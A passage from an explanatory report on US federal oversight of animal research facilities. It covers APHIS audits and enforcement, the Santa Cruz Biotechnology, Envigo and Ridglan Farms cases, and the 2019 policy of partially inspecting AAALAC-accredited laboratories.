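Many violators' cases never got as far as the worksheet. By 2011 APHIS had more than 2,000 open investigations across all its programmes, and each often took about 20 months. Its enforcement branch set Animal Care a goal of closing 646 old or weak cases. Animal Care closed 392, 211 with an official warning and 181 with no action.

Under Animal Care's own criteria, at least 59 of these cases should have stayed open because they involved grave violations, such as animal deaths, or repeated ones. All 59 violators received warning letters. One was an Oregon laboratory where two rabbits had broken their legs. A veterinarian decided to put one down, but staff brought a healthy rabbit by mistake, and it died. Animal Care officials said they thought they had to meet the goal, but the former head of enforcement told the auditors that it had never been mandatory.

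APHIS reported that open cases fell by 80 percent between 2011 and 2014, and that the average time to investigate and act on a violation fell from 632 days to 328. Faster action is useful because a fine imposed two years after an animal's death has little effect, but the number of open cases fell partly because APHIS dropped some of them.

The 2005 audit found that APHIS's eastern office was more lenient with violators than its western office. In fiscal 2002 to 2004, the eastern office took no action against 126 of 475 confirmed violators, compared with 18 of 439 in the west. An eastern manager called enforcement "a tool of last resort" and preferred education. The east had 60 percent of all laboratories but 44 of the 50 with the most violations.

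The auditors took this as a sign that leniency encourages violations. The evidence is suggestive, but differences between inspectors could explain part of the gap, since a strict inspector writes more citations at the same laboratory than a relaxed one. More than half of the eastern veterinarians interviewed thought their region did not support their work or enforce the Act as firmly as it should.

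### What APHIS promised and what it did

APHIS agreed with 19 of the 20 recommendations in 2005 and all 15 in 2014, at least in their intent, but it did not always do what the auditors had asked.

The clearest success is in recording which protocols inspectors choose to read. APHIS promised a standard list where inspectors would record their choices and reasons, and the current inspection guide has a worksheet for the selection. A supervisor can now see which protocols an inspector picked, although the worksheet doesn't give the inspector more time to read them.

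APHIS also promised to shorten inspections of laboratories without animals. It now states that it inspects research facilities "that use regulated animals" at least once a year, which is narrower than the Act's wording and suggests that it changed its practice. Since 2021 it has also been able to cancel dormant registrations, but about 225 facilities seem to have reported no covered animals for 2025, which suggests that many dormant registrations remain.

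The auditors wanted committees with many violations to review experiments more often, and wanted the regulations to specify in more detail what those reviews should include. APHIS replied that changing the rules would take too long and offered written guidance instead. In 2021 it moved policy in the opposite direction, replacing the yearly review with a complete review every three years.

The outcomes of two other promises are hard to trace. APHIS said it would start revising the annual report form in January 2015 so that companies could give figures for each site. The web page for the audit, USDA OIG's *APHIS Oversight of Research Facilities*, lists only this one of the original 15 recommendations and gives no status for it. On settlement discounts, APHIS promised only to hold a meeting by September 2015 and consider a change.

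Congress carried out the older recommendation to raise fines, and raised them for all businesses under the Act. APHIS replaced its poor database, which had listed one facility's last inspection as August 2994, and the 2014 auditors found no fault with the new system. APHIS staff had also become better at applying the penalty guidelines. In 2010, the auditors found that staff had misused the guidelines in 32 of 94 cases. In the later audit, they found that staff had set fines too low in only four of 29.

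In 2005, the auditors asked whether a laboratory's institutional official could be personally liable for neglecting the job. The department's lawyers said no, unless the official also did regulated work with animals. Otherwise, the laboratory alone is responsible, so an executive who ignores an inspector's reports risks only the company's money.

### Later evidence from dog breeders

The USDA's auditors do not appear to have examined laboratory inspections again. The public safety section of the inspector general's report for the six months to March 2026 describes three cases of dogfighting or cockfighting and no audit of animal research. The latest audit evidence on laboratories therefore dates from before April 2013.

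Newer evidence comes from dog breeders, whom the same Animal Care unit inspects. Auditors again accompanied inspectors for USDA OIG's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections*, published in February 2025. In 57 percent of the routine inspections they watched, the inspector skipped at least one required element, such as vaccination records, food storage or some of the enclosures. At one site, two inspectors did not notice that the dogs had no water until someone pointed it out, and only one of them then cited the breeder.

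APHIS also carried out 29 percent of the inspections late, which inspectors blamed on a lack of staff. The scheduling software, which was newer than the system the 2014 auditors had approved, miscalculated some due dates. Most of the counts are blacked out in the published audit, so readers can't tell whether these percentages cover a few breeders or hundreds.

The incomplete inspections are the finding most relevant to laboratories. Veterinarians who inspect laboratories also inspect some breeders, and they now seem to be leaving inspections incomplete in much the way their predecessors did in 2011. The late inspections are a weaker guide to how laboratories are inspected, because the Act requires inspections at least once a year only for laboratories.

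The auditors were more positive about enforcement, concluding that APHIS had consistently followed its own process against breeders with confirmed violations. In fiscal 2023 the agency collected just over $222,000 from 15 settlements with businesses of all kinds, an average of about $14,800. That average is more than twice the 2012 median, though one or two large settlements could account for the difference.

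Closing an audit recommendation does not always fix the problem, as APHIS's handling of public complaints shows. A 2021 audit of breeders found that APHIS had failed to consistently address or document more than 45 percent of the complaints it received over two years, according to Vermont Law and Graduate School. Delcianna Winders, the law professor who had commented on the Neuralink investigation, argued there that such failures affect laboratories too. APHIS agreed to fix the process, and by the end of fiscal 2023 the department's chief financial officer had closed every recommendation from that audit. But the 2025 audit found that APHIS had missed its own deadline for 69 percent of the complaints the auditors checked.

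## Violations at three companies: Santa Cruz Biotechnology, Envigo and Ridglan Farms

The auditors mostly found careless work, such as an unread protocol or a wrong number in a report. Three companies had far worse problems. Santa Cruz Biotechnology made antibodies from the blood of goats and rabbits, while Envigo and Ridglan Farms bred beagles for laboratories.

All three companies sold animals or products taken from them, for which the Act requires a dealer's licence, and also used animals in research, for which it requires registration. This affected how each case ended, because APHIS can take away a licence but not a registration.

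### Santa Cruz Biotechnology's hidden goats

Santa Cruz Biotechnology was one of the world's largest suppliers of antibodies for research. It had its headquarters in Dallas and at least 152 employees in Santa Cruz, California (Gumz, 2016, *Santa Cruz Biotech to close research lab, pay $3.5M fine*). To make such antibodies, a company injects an animal with a foreign substance, waits for its immune system to respond and then collects its blood.

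Inspectors had reported poor treatment of animals at Santa Cruz Biotechnology for years, according to BuzzFeed News' *Santa Cruz Biotech Loses License, Fined Record $3.5 Million*. APHIS filed three complaints against the company, in July 2012, November 2014 and August 2015. These complaints are formal accusations that go before an administrative law judge at the US Department of Agriculture. APHIS alleged violations that included leaving goats with coyote and snake bites untreated, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biotech firm to pay $3.5M fine to settle animal-abuse case*. Inspectors also said that someone had shot a goat in the head instead of putting it down humanely.

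In 2012 inspectors reported finding what HuffPost called "a barn full of hidden animals", which earlier inspections had missed. The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, put the number at about 800 goats, according to Ars Technica's *Record fine levied against biotech firm for research-animal abuse*.

The public record doesn't establish how inspectors found the barn or how long the company had kept goats there. APHIS's notice of the settlement doesn't mention the barn. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no judge ruled on them. The evidence could have been tested at a hearing scheduled for August 15, 2016, but USDA's chief administrative law judge canceled the hearing on the day of the settlement (USDA, *Cancellation of Hearing*, 2016).

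Inspectors could miss 800 goats because APHIS learns where a company keeps its animals mainly from the company itself. If the company leaves a barn off its list of sites and the goats off its records, the inspector's count still matches the records and nothing looks wrong. To find the barn, inspectors would need information from another source, such as a tip from an employee, a feed bill, or antibody sales too large for the declared herd.

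### What the Santa Cruz settlement took away

The company settled on May 19, 2016. The terms appear in the notice from APHIS (2016):

- a civil penalty of $3.5 million;
- an order to stop violating the Act;
- revocation of the dealer's licence from December 31, 2016;
- a letter from the company, by May 31, asking APHIS to cancel its research registration.

APHIS needed the company's agreement to end the registration (the last item), and got it while three complaints were pending and the dealer's licence was at risk. Several news reports wrongly described this as APHIS revoking a research licence.

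Akst reports in *Antibody Maker Loses License Over Animal Welfare Violations* that the $3.5 million fine was about ten times larger than any earlier one under the Act. It equals the maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation for 350 violations. It was also about 560 times the median settlement in 2012, which the inspector general's auditors calculated to be $6,251.

The settlement required the company to stop producing antibodies from species the Act covers, according to an American Physiological Society article reprinted in Speaking of Research's *Santa Cruz Biotechnology and the USDA* (2016). The company could still make antibodies with purpose-bred mice, which APHIS would not inspect. It could also keep selling goat and rabbit products that had been in stock on August 21, 2015, until the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News therefore overstated the terms when it reported that the settlement would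 put the company out of the antibody business.

APHIS did eventually use its own powers to act on what it found in this case. But 46 months passed between the first complaint and the settlement, and the company kept its licence throughout.

### Envigo's licence without an inspection

Envigo bred beagles in Cumberland County, Virginia, at a site it took over from another company in June 2019. The site held about 5,000 dogs at a time. In 2021, Envigo shipped 4,675 dogs for about $5 million, or roughly $1,080 each, according to the charges attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*. Envigo and its parent company, Inotiv, later accepted those charges as true.

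When applying for a search warrant in 2022, Stanley Wojtkonski, a special agent of the USDA's inspector general, wrote that Envigo had a dealer's licence for breeding and a research registration for the dogs and cats used in experiments at the site. He put these dogs and cats at less than about 2 percent of the animals there (*Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*).

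Envigo's Cumberland site apparently never had the inspection that should come before a licence. Envigo left the site off its application in June 2019, and the licence APHIS issued in July did not include it. In September an Envigo employee emailed APHIS to ask it to add the site. Wojtkonski found no record of a pre-licence inspection and noted that "technically" Envigo had been doing business there without a licence.

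APHIS carried out a focused inspection in August 2019, cited no violations, and did not return until July 2021. If the research registration already applied to Cumberland, APHIS seems to have missed a required yearly inspection. The pandemic may explain part of the gap.

### Ten months of citations

On July 20, 2021, inspectors began a three-day visit and found the first of more than 60 violations. They came back in October, November and March 2022.

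| Visit | Type | Rules broken | Direct or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Routine | 18 | 10 |
| October 2021 | Focused | 13 | 7 |
| November 2021 | Routine | 26 | 14 |
| March 2022 | Focused | 5 | 2 |

On May 3, 2022, they cited Envigo once more, for a violation they had already recorded at earlier visits.

In July 2021 Envigo's records showed that more than 300 puppies had died of "unknown causes" since January. Staff could not identify a cause for another 173 because the bodies had begun to decompose. Inspectors saw nursing mothers that staff had left without food for 42 hours to reduce their milk. The food was in the cage door, turned so that the dogs could smell it but not reach it. Records also showed that dogs in neighbouring kennels had injured 71 others by pulling an ear, tail or other body part through the kennel wall. Envigo had killed all 71, including those with minor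 injuries.

Many of Envigo's problems came from having too few staff. In October, 17 people were responsible for cleaning, daily checks and medical treatment for almost 5,000 dogs, or nearly 300 dogs each. In November, inspectors found 30 dogs with untreated severe dental disease and another 34 with conditions that no one had noticed. In one building, 25 puppies had died of cold over eight weeks.

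Envigo's floors are the clearest example of a violation that citations failed to correct. In July, inspectors cited the floors for gaps wide enough to trap a dog's foot and told Envigo to fix them. In October, they saw puppies' legs passing through the gaps. In November, they found six dogs stuck and gave Envigo until February 11 to fix the floors. In March, they found two more dogs stuck and at least 130 enclosures with gaps large enough for a foot or leg. In May, two dogs in a single building were trapped.

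The inspectors at Cumberland found the violations, described them in detail and returned to check on them. APHIS had the power to seek a fine or suspend the company's licence, but it did neither before the search in May 2022.

### Why APHIS did not act

The Justice Department subpoenaed two of the USDA's top animal welfare officials to ask why they had taken no action against Envigo, according to Reuters reporters Lynch and Levy. Their timeline draws on more than 800 pages of internal records that PETA obtained. On September 30, 2021, inspector Rachel Perez-Baum asked APHIS to send four or five inspectors to the site.

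The USDA refused extra staff for the inspections, according to the ASPCA's *Mass USDA Corruption and Cover-Up Exposed Through Envigo Case*, which summarizes Reuters' findings. Managers also ordered an inspection report cut from 107 pages to 22, and later removed its author, the team leader, without giving a reason. The ASPCA, an animal protection charity, calls this a cover-up.

The shorter November report was not necessarily dishonest, since it still listed violations of 26 rules, enough to justify action. Refusing more staff after finding hundreds of dead puppies is harder to defend. Whatever the motive, APHIS already had the evidence it needed, so more would probably not have changed what it did.

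### Who else knew

Envigo's managers knew of problems with the veterinary care well before the inspectors arrived. Site supervisors had repeatedly asked for the attending veterinarian to be replaced. In February 2021, one supervisor watched the veterinarian mishandle surgery on five dogs and sent executives a list of concerns. A human resources manager recommended dismissal. The executives decided to keep the veterinarian, who stayed until April 2022. The chief operating officer said it was hard to find another one for the site.

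The company also knew the water was unsafe. It gave employees bottled water and sometimes posted notices telling them to boil tap water, while the dogs drank from the same contaminated supply.

PETA had someone working undercover at Cumberland when inspectors came in July 2021. APHIS released the inspection results almost four months later, on November 15, at about the same time as PETA published its own investigation, according to PETA's *USDA Cites NIH-Contracted Int'l Breeding Facility for Dozens of Violations* (2021). PETA claims in *Guilty! Envigo Convicted, Fined $22 Million in Historic Plea Agreement* (2024) that its work prompted both the citations and the search.

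PETA's role is hard to measure. The warrant application mentions a confidential source, and several of its pages are redacted, but the unredacted pages rely almost entirely on APHIS inspection reports. Those reports already contained a strong case, though public pressure may well have made prosecutors look at them.

Virginia's state veterinarian also went to inspect the site under an arrangement with state senators, but Senator Dave Marsden said the inspection "turned into more of a visit than a detailed investigation", DogTime reported in November 2021. Marsden proposed stationing a full-time inspector at the site, paid by the company but working for the state.

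AAALAC had the least excuse for missing the problem, because since 2019 APHIS has treated its accreditation as a reason to inspect a laboratory less thoroughly. According to the American Anti-Vivisection Society (AAVS), which cites Envigo's own timeline, AAALAC representatives visited in February 2022, found nothing that needed correcting and recommended full accreditation. APHIS found the 130 faulty enclosures only weeks later. Gaps in a kennel floor do not usually appear that quickly, so they were probably there during the visit, even if conditions had improved since November.

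### The search and the surrender of the dogs

On May 18, 2022, agents from the inspector general's office and other law enforcement officers began a search that lasted several days. The warrant allowed them to take only dogs that a veterinarian judged to be in acute distress, meaning they needed immediate care for a life-threatening condition or other suffering. They took 145 dogs on the first day, according to National Geographic, and 445 in all (446 in some accounts), roughly one in ten of the dogs at the site.

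The Justice Department sued Envigo the next day, and a judge issued a temporary restraining order two days after that. The judge still allowed Envigo to complete the sale of 500 of its remaining 3,000 dogs, according to The Scientist. In July, Envigo agreed to hand over the rest to the Humane Society of the United States, and by early September they had all left.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia's *Envigo Consent Decree* (2022), the July agreement also settled the USDA's claims over the site as long as Envigo complied with it, so APHIS could no longer fine the company for the violations its inspectors had recorded. Envigo paid no penalty at that stage, and the USDA had just renewed its licence for another year, as the ASPCA complained in *USDA Fails Dogs Yet Again, Allowing Breeders to Break the Law* (2022). The agreement did not protect the company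 from criminal charges.

### How the fine reached $22 million

On June 3, 2024, one Envigo company pleaded guilty to conspiring to knowingly violate the Animal Welfare Act. Another pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act, because the site's treatment plant had discharged badly treated wastewater into a local waterway. The total cost was over $35 million, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Animal Breeder Pleads Guilty to Animal Welfare and Pollution Crimes* breaks down:

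- $22 million in criminal fines, half for each crime;
- at least $7 million to improve the group's facilities and staffing beyond what the Act requires;
- $3.5 million for environmental work in Cumberland County;
- about $1.9 million to the Humane Society for its help with the investigation;
- about $1.1 million to a Virginia task force on animal fighting.

APHIS could not have imposed a penalty close to this. If the agency had counted each of the 63 citations as one violation, the fine at $10,000 per violation would have been $630,000, before any discount for settling.

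The difference comes from general criminal law. The maximum fine for the animal welfare conspiracy was $200,000 or twice the company's "gross gain", whichever was higher. Prosecutors calculated the gain as all the money Envigo received for Cumberland dogs from the start of 2020 to May 2022:

$4,442,030 + $5,044,888 + $1,625,648 = $11,112,566.

The maximum fine was twice that, or $22,225,132. The company paid $11 million on this count, about half the maximum and almost exactly its revenue from selling the dogs. Because the calculation uses sales instead of profit, the fine was more than the company could have saved on staff and repairs.

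The fine is the largest in any case under the Act, but the other terms may matter more to the animals. None of Inotiv's companies may breed or sell dogs. They must give primates climbing space and daily foraging tasks, and commission outside studies of how many staff they need. For small animals, inspectors must be able to see toys and play areas in use, and a written plan is not enough. An independent monitor checks compliance at the company's expense.

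The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution. Envigo's executives had kept a veterinarian they knew was inadequate, but only the companies pleaded guilty in this case.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2024), filed before sentencing, describes compliance issues that had come up since the plea in June. Prosecutors did not consider these issues a reason to abandon the agreement. The court accepted the agreement and sentenced the companies to the agreed fine and at least three years of probation. The monitor started work in January 2025 and had delivered three reports by July 2026, the latest being Inotiv's *Compliance Monitor Report* (2026).

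### Inotiv's account

Inotiv bought Envigo in November 2021, when the worst inspection was under way or about to begin. Inotiv says it immediately invested about $3 million in the site and its staffing and made "considerable strides" before the government halted its progress.

The fall from 26 violations in November to five in March gives this some support. But the March visit was a focused inspection, so the numbers are not comparable, and all five violations were repeats. Prosecutors acknowledged in the charges Inotiv accepted that Envigo had taken a series of steps, but called them insufficient. Two months after the March visit, veterinarians found 445 dogs in acute distress.

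Todd Kim, then head of the Justice Department's environment division, gave a simpler explanation for the violations. He said Envigo had "placed profit before compliance with the law" by not spending enough on upgrades and trained staff.

APHIS also has trouble getting less notorious breeders to correct violations. In a 2025 audit, the inspector general found uncorrected violations at 80 percent of the dog breeders visited, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Beagle Breeder Under Investigation*. The violations ranged from matted hair to a lack of water, so most of these breeders were probably not nearly as bad as Envigo.

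### Ridglan Farms and its two records

Ridglan Farms, in Blue Mounds, Wisconsin, had bred beagles for research since 1966 and was the second-largest such breeder in the country. Because it also did its own research, the Act covered it as both a dealer and a research facility. It also needed a Wisconsin breeding licence.

Wisconsin recorded nearly 500 violations at Ridglan Farms, while the USDA took no enforcement action, according to CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life*. Federal inspectors had visited 15 times since 2014, and the same man had led the inspections for over a decade, according to Rise for Animals' *Same USDA Inspector Assigned to Every Ridglan Inspection*. The federal record contained four findings, none critical. Two dated from 2026, after the USDA brought in a different inspector, according to Rise for Animals.

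Wisconsin counted over 100 times as many violations as the USDA, but the totals aren't directly comparable. The two governments applied different rules, and an inspector can count a faulty practice once or once for every dog. A gap this wide still needs explaining, particularly because the main allegation concerned surgery. According to Animal Wellness Action, a group that campaigned against Ridglan, former employees and state veterinarians had documented illegal operations going back to 2017. A special prosecutor later concluded that the company had performed eye procedures in violation of state veterinary standards.

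The federal Act has its own rules on veterinary care and anaesthesia, so an APHIS inspector could have asked who was operating on the dogs and how. An inspector who has visited the same kennel for ten years may stop asking such questions, and the two findings under a new inspector fit that explanation. But by then Ridglan was also under intense public scrutiny, which would make any inspector more careful.

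### How Ridglan closed

In January 2025 a county judge, Rhonda Lanford, appointed a special prosecutor to investigate possible animal cruelty at Ridglan Farms. The state's Veterinary Examining Board restricted surgery there and in September suspended the licence of Ridglan's lead veterinarian.

In October, Ridglan signed an agreement to give up its state breeding licence by July 1, 2026, according to FOX6 News' *Wisconsin dog breeder to give up license to avoid criminal charges*. In return, the prosecutor would not bring felony charges. WGLR (2025), a local radio station, reported that the agreement did not cover Ridglan's research business. Animal Wellness Action objected that the agreement left the dogs at risk for another eight months.

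In March 2026, protesters broke in and took 30 dogs, and police arrested dozens of people. In April, a large group tried again, and police drove them back with tear gas and pepper spray, according to Fortune (2026).

Negotiation freed far more dogs. On May 1, rescue groups announced that they would buy 1,500 of them (FOX6 News, *Ridglan beagle rescue signals animal testing shift in America*). In June, Ridglan agreed to end its testing as well and donate its remaining dogs to Big Dog Ranch Rescue, a Florida charity, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Controversial breeder Ridglan donates remaining dogs to rescue, reportedly to close doors*. The last dogs left on August 12, bringing the total since May 1 to more than 2,100 (Polcyn, 2026, *Ridglan Farms beagles*).

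The prosecutor's agreement was probably the main cause of the sale. Five months before the first break-in, Ridglan had agreed to stop breeding dogs, and a company that can no longer breed dogs has little reason to keep 2,000 of them. The break-ins may have hastened the sale by making Ridglan more expensive to run and harder to defend in public.

Ridglan denies mistreating animals. No court has convicted it, and the October agreement means that no jury will hear the special prosecutor's evidence on those charges. Ridglan has also cited its federal inspections as proof that its dogs were well cared for. Rise for Animals considers those inspections a sham, but a company is entitled to cite the official record. A weak inspection can therefore do more harm than missing a violation, because the company can use the clean report as evidence when somebody else investigates.

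### Different failures, different remedies

At Santa Cruz, APHIS failed to find the goats because they were not at the company's declared sites. Inspecting those sites more often would have helped little. Checking the list of sites against purchases and sales, or encouraging employees to report, would have been more effective.

At Envigo, APHIS failed to act on what its inspectors found. They recorded grave violations within three days of arriving in July 2021, but the dogs stayed there for another ten months. Sending more inspectors would have produced more citations for the same violations. A second body, the inspector general's office, ended the violations. It could investigate crimes and take the case to prosecutors without APHIS's approval.

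Ridglan is harder to classify because APHIS had no serious findings of its own to act on. But it had access to the state's findings for at least part of the time, and its inspectors could have checked them. The remedy might be as simple as changing inspectors regularly and requiring them to follow up on what state officials find.

These are three of the worst known cases, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Among the three, outsiders played a larger role where APHIS did less. APHIS brought the Santa Cruz case itself, federal prosecutors took over at Envigo, and at Ridglan the pressure came from a state judge, a special prosecutor and campaigners.

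### If they had been only laboratories

The Act makes it a crime for dealers, exhibitors and operators of animal auctions to knowingly break its rules, but it does not list research facilities. If a drug company kept 5,000 beagles in the same conditions as Envigo did, but used them all in its own experiments and sold none, it would need only a registration, and prosecutors could not charge it with this crime, which was central to the Envigo case.

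Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws. They could charge the company with polluting a river or with lying to inspectors, which was one of the suspected crimes in the Envigo warrant. They might also try state cruelty law, although that ultimately failed in the Silver Spring case.

No authority ordered any of the three companies to stop doing research, even when licences were at stake. Santa Cruz cancelled its registration as part of a settlement. Envigo's July 2022 agreement banned only activities at Cumberland that need a licence, so under its wording the company could have continued experiments there. Ridglan's agreement with the special prosecutor did not restrict its laboratory, and the testing ended only because the company later agreed to stop.

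## Partial inspections of accredited laboratories since 2019

In February 2019, APHIS told its inspectors to stop making full yearly inspections of laboratories that AAALAC had accredited. On each visit they were to examine only the animals, the premises or the records, and to change the focus the next year. APHIS did not announce the policy, which became public two years later, after two advocacy groups sued for the documents.

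### How the policy began

Research organizations had asked for a similar policy. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents biomedical researchers, had recommended that the USDA treat accreditation as a reason for fewer inspections. But PETA (2018) argued in a letter that oversight should not pass to private, industry-friendly bodies that work in secret.

In January 2018, APHIS asked the public whether fewer inspections would be enough to encourage facilities to use private inspection programmes, and gave AAALAC's as an example. *Secret Policy Uncovered Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2021), a press release from the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic, which represented the two groups, reports that APHIS received more than 35,000 comments. According to the Fourth Circuit's 2025 decision, the "vast majority" of commenters, on all sides of the issue,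 wanted APHIS to keep full responsibility for inspections. On May 25, 2018, APHIS announced that it would not set new criteria for recognizing private programmes when deciding how often to inspect.

Nine months later it issued the new instructions in a list of questions and answers for staff. An official wrote in the accompanying email, "We are using a low-key approach. There will be no stakeholder announcement." The document was for internal use only, and staff were told that its contents would not appear in the published inspection guide.

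The announcement and the policy are consistent on a narrow reading, because the announcement was about how often APHIS inspects, and an accredited laboratory still gets a visit every year. The USDA's lawyers later argued in court that the 2019 policy was distinct from the 2018 proposal. But the commenters had asked APHIS to keep full responsibility for inspections, and few could have guessed that it would keep the same number of visits but have inspectors look at less.

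Focused inspections of accredited laboratories predate the 2019 policy, but they were "discretionary", according to an internal APHIS document quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Rise for Animals v. Vilsack*. The policy made them compulsory and, for the first time, let them count as the yearly inspection the Act requires.

### How a records request exposed it

The two groups were the Animal Legal Defense Fund and Rise for Animals, then called the New England Anti-Vivisection Society. In 2014 they had petitioned the USDA for clearer standards on the psychological well-being of laboratory primates. The USDA refused in October 2019, eight months after the partial inspection policy began. One reason it gave was that the existing rules were enforceable because inspectors "examine and document all areas of care and treatment" covered by the Act.

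The groups had heard rumours of a change. In June 2020 they requested APHIS's inspection instructions under the Freedom of Information Act, and in October they sued because the agency had not produced them. The case settled after APHIS handed over more than a thousand pages of records. A student at the Harvard clinic found the policy in those pages.

The USDA had also repeated its claim about "all areas" to a federal judge in a separate lawsuit over the primate petition. It filed a correction in March 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *New England Anti-Vivisection Society v. Goldentyer* (2023). The clinic publicized the policy on May 5, and *Science* reported it in *USDA now only partially inspects some animal labs* (Grimm, 2021).

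### What an inspector sees in a given year

Suppose the company with the rabbits, pigs and macaques has AAALAC accreditation. An inspector might look at its animals one year, its premises the next and its records the year after. The company can ask for a full inspection, but the inspector cannot choose to do one just to be thorough. The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic says some inspectors asked for permission to do full inspections and were told that it would not be "fair" to the laboratories.

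However, if an inspector finds "certain levels of noncompliance" during a focused visit, which the Fourth Circuit does not specify, the visit must become a routine inspection of the whole facility. This safeguard works only if the inspector finds a problem in the part chosen for that year. An inspector who has come to read records, for example, may have no reason to walk through the animal rooms and so may miss a macaque's untreated wound.

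With a three-year rotation, an inspector looks at the animals once every three fiscal years, but the gap can be longer because a visit can fall at any time in the fiscal year. An inspector who saw the macaques in October 2025 might not see them again until September 2029, almost four years later. *Animal or Industry Welfare?* (Beck, 2025), an article by a participant in the groups' lawsuit, says inspectors could also choose a fourth option, a sample of some or all of the three areas. If the sample left out the animals, the gap would be a year longer.

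During these gaps between federal visits, the company's veterinarian and animal care staff still see the animals, and its committee must still inspect every six months.

Rotation delays the discovery of lasting problems and makes short-lived ones easier to miss. If visits are evenly spaced and inspectors never miss a fault, a cage door that stays broken until an inspector notices it will be broken for an average of six months with yearly checks of the premises, and eighteen months with a check every third year. If a rabbit falls ill and dies within two weeks, the chance that an inspector is checking the animals at the right time is two-thirds lower with a check every third year than with yearly checks.

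Rotation also makes it harder to compare different kinds of evidence. In a full inspection, an inspector who sees a pig limping can read its protocol and medical record the same afternoon. If the inspector can look only at animals that year, the pig may be dead before anyone inspects its records.

### How AAALAC accredits a laboratory

AAALAC bases its accreditation decision on the laboratory's description of its animal programme and a tour by two or more representatives. A laboratory with deficiencies may get conditional accreditation until it corrects them. An accredited laboratory sends AAALAC a report every year and has a scheduled visit every three years, according to Goodman, Chandna and Borch in *Does Accreditation by the Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal...* (2014). AAALAC also has a programme of focused mid-cycle visits, which AAALAC International's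 *FAQs* cover in a separate section.

Fees depend on floor area. In 2013, a laboratory of 100,000 to 199,999 square feet paid $10,875 to apply and $7,350 each year after that.

AAALAC schedules its visits, so laboratories have time to prepare. In August 2026, the University of Maryland's *Animal Research CUE Sheet* (2026) told researchers that AAALAC would visit in November, asked them to be available as escorts, and promised checklists of things to look out for. This preparation may well improve conditions for the animals, but it also means that the visitors see the laboratory at its best. APHIS tries to avoid this by arriving unannounced.

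AAALAC can put a laboratory with serious deficiencies on probation for up to 12 months, extend that by up to another 12, and then start proceedings to revoke accreditation. It tells only the laboratory about the probation. The laboratory remains accredited throughout, so under the 2019 policy it would still get only a partial federal inspection. According to the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic, APHIS also told inspectors not to ask for proof that a laboratory's accreditation was current.

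Accreditation is voluntary, but laboratories have strong reasons to want it. By 2009, the 100 institutions with the most NIH funding were all accredited. NIH accepts accreditation in place of a laboratory's own inspection reports, and the Defense Department waives its site inspection for accredited contractors. A speaker at a 2009 seminar held by OLAW, the NIH office that oversees laboratory animal welfare, suggested that accreditation might decide between two equally rated research proposals.

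### The case for partial inspections, and against

APHIS gave three reasons in the internal document: inspectors were worried about their workload, inspections should be consistent, and time saved at accredited laboratories could go to sites that "present greater risks to animal welfare."

Inspectors did have a heavy workload, as the veterinarians in the inspector general's 2014 audit had said. An inspector who spends a whole visit on records may find more problems than one who hurries through everything.

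The argument about consistency is weaker, because APHIS could also have treated accredited laboratories alike by inspecting all of them fully. While focused visits were optional, two similar accredited laboratories could get very different inspections, depending on the inspector. Making focused visits compulsory ended that, and probably explains why managers thought a full inspection would be unfair.

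Critics' first objection is that AAALAC has a conflict of interest, because it depends on fees from the laboratories it judges. One laboratory's $7,350 fee is unlikely to sway it. AAALAC may feel more pressure to keep prestigious institutions, because accreditation is worth more if the best-known ones have it. "AAALAC wants everybody to stay accredited," Larry Carbone, the laboratory animal veterinarian who estimated rodent numbers, told Beck. Carbone recalled that after a bad visit to a Harvard laboratory about 12 years earlier, AAALAC did not want to lose Harvard. He said that in such cases AAALAC works hard with the institution to bring it up to standard. That is good for the animals if it succeeds, but it makes accreditation a poor indicator of which laboratories have problems now.

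The critics also say that AAALAC applies different standards. Its stated standards for American laboratories include both the Act and the National Research Council's guide to laboratory animal care, as Goodman and colleagues note. The Harvard Animal Law & Policy Clinic therefore went too far in claiming that AAALAC "does not even apply" the Act's standards when it decides on accreditation. The guide is more flexible than the Act's rules in places, and it leaves more to professional judgment. But AAALAC also looks at rats and mice, which APHIS inspectors ignore.

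Congress considered relying on AAALAC long before 2019. While it was drafting the original Act in the 1960s, Senator Clark compared the idea to "setting a fox to watch the chicken coop." In 1985, when Congress required yearly laboratory inspections, the USDA asked to defer to AAALAC and Congress again declined, according to Beck.

APHIS's third reason is that inspectors should concentrate on riskier sites. This reason is the most important because it can be checked against the inspection records. It holds only if accredited laboratories are less risky than unaccredited ones.

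### Do accredited laboratories have more violations?

The figures that critics cite most often come from Rise for Animals' *Rise’s Data Sinks Industry’s Narrative in Science Magazine* (2025). The group went through more than 14,000 inspection records from 2014 to 2025. Accredited laboratories were about 42 percent of those inspected, but they received 485 of the 659 direct and critical citations, or about 73 percent. The rate of serious citations per accredited laboratory, divided by the rate for other laboratories, is

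(73 ÷ 42) / (27 ÷ 58) ≈ 3.7.

The 73 percent is a share of citations, not of laboratories, so a few accredited institutions with many citations could account for much of it. The figures therefore don't show that an accredited laboratory is 3.7 times as likely to have a serious violation.

Accredited laboratories also tend to be much larger. In fiscal 2010 and 2011 they had an average of 4,194 covered animals, against 1,111 at other laboratories, according to Goodman and colleagues. Multiplying these averages by the number of laboratories in each group (315 and 508) shows that the accredited ones had about 70 percent of the animals. They received 73 percent of the serious citations. The two percentages come from different years and the comparison is rough, but it suggests little or no difference in serious citations per animal.

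In a hypothetical case, one laboratory has 4,000 rabbits and four serious citations, and another has 1,000 rabbits and one serious citation. The first has 80 percent of the citations, but its rabbits are no worse off, because both laboratories have one citation per 1,000 rabbits. Judging the risk to an animal requires knowing how many animals each laboratory has, what it does to them and how closely inspectors looked.

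Goodman and colleagues tried to account for laboratory size. Two of the three authors worked for PETA and the third was its paid consultant, though the data came from the USDA and the paper was peer-reviewed. They counted citations of all kinds at 823 laboratories over two years. Accredited laboratories averaged 2.13 citations and the others 1.56, or 37 percent more for accredited laboratories. The difference fell to 24 percent after they adjusted for the number of animals and for region, because inspectors cited eastern laboratories more often.

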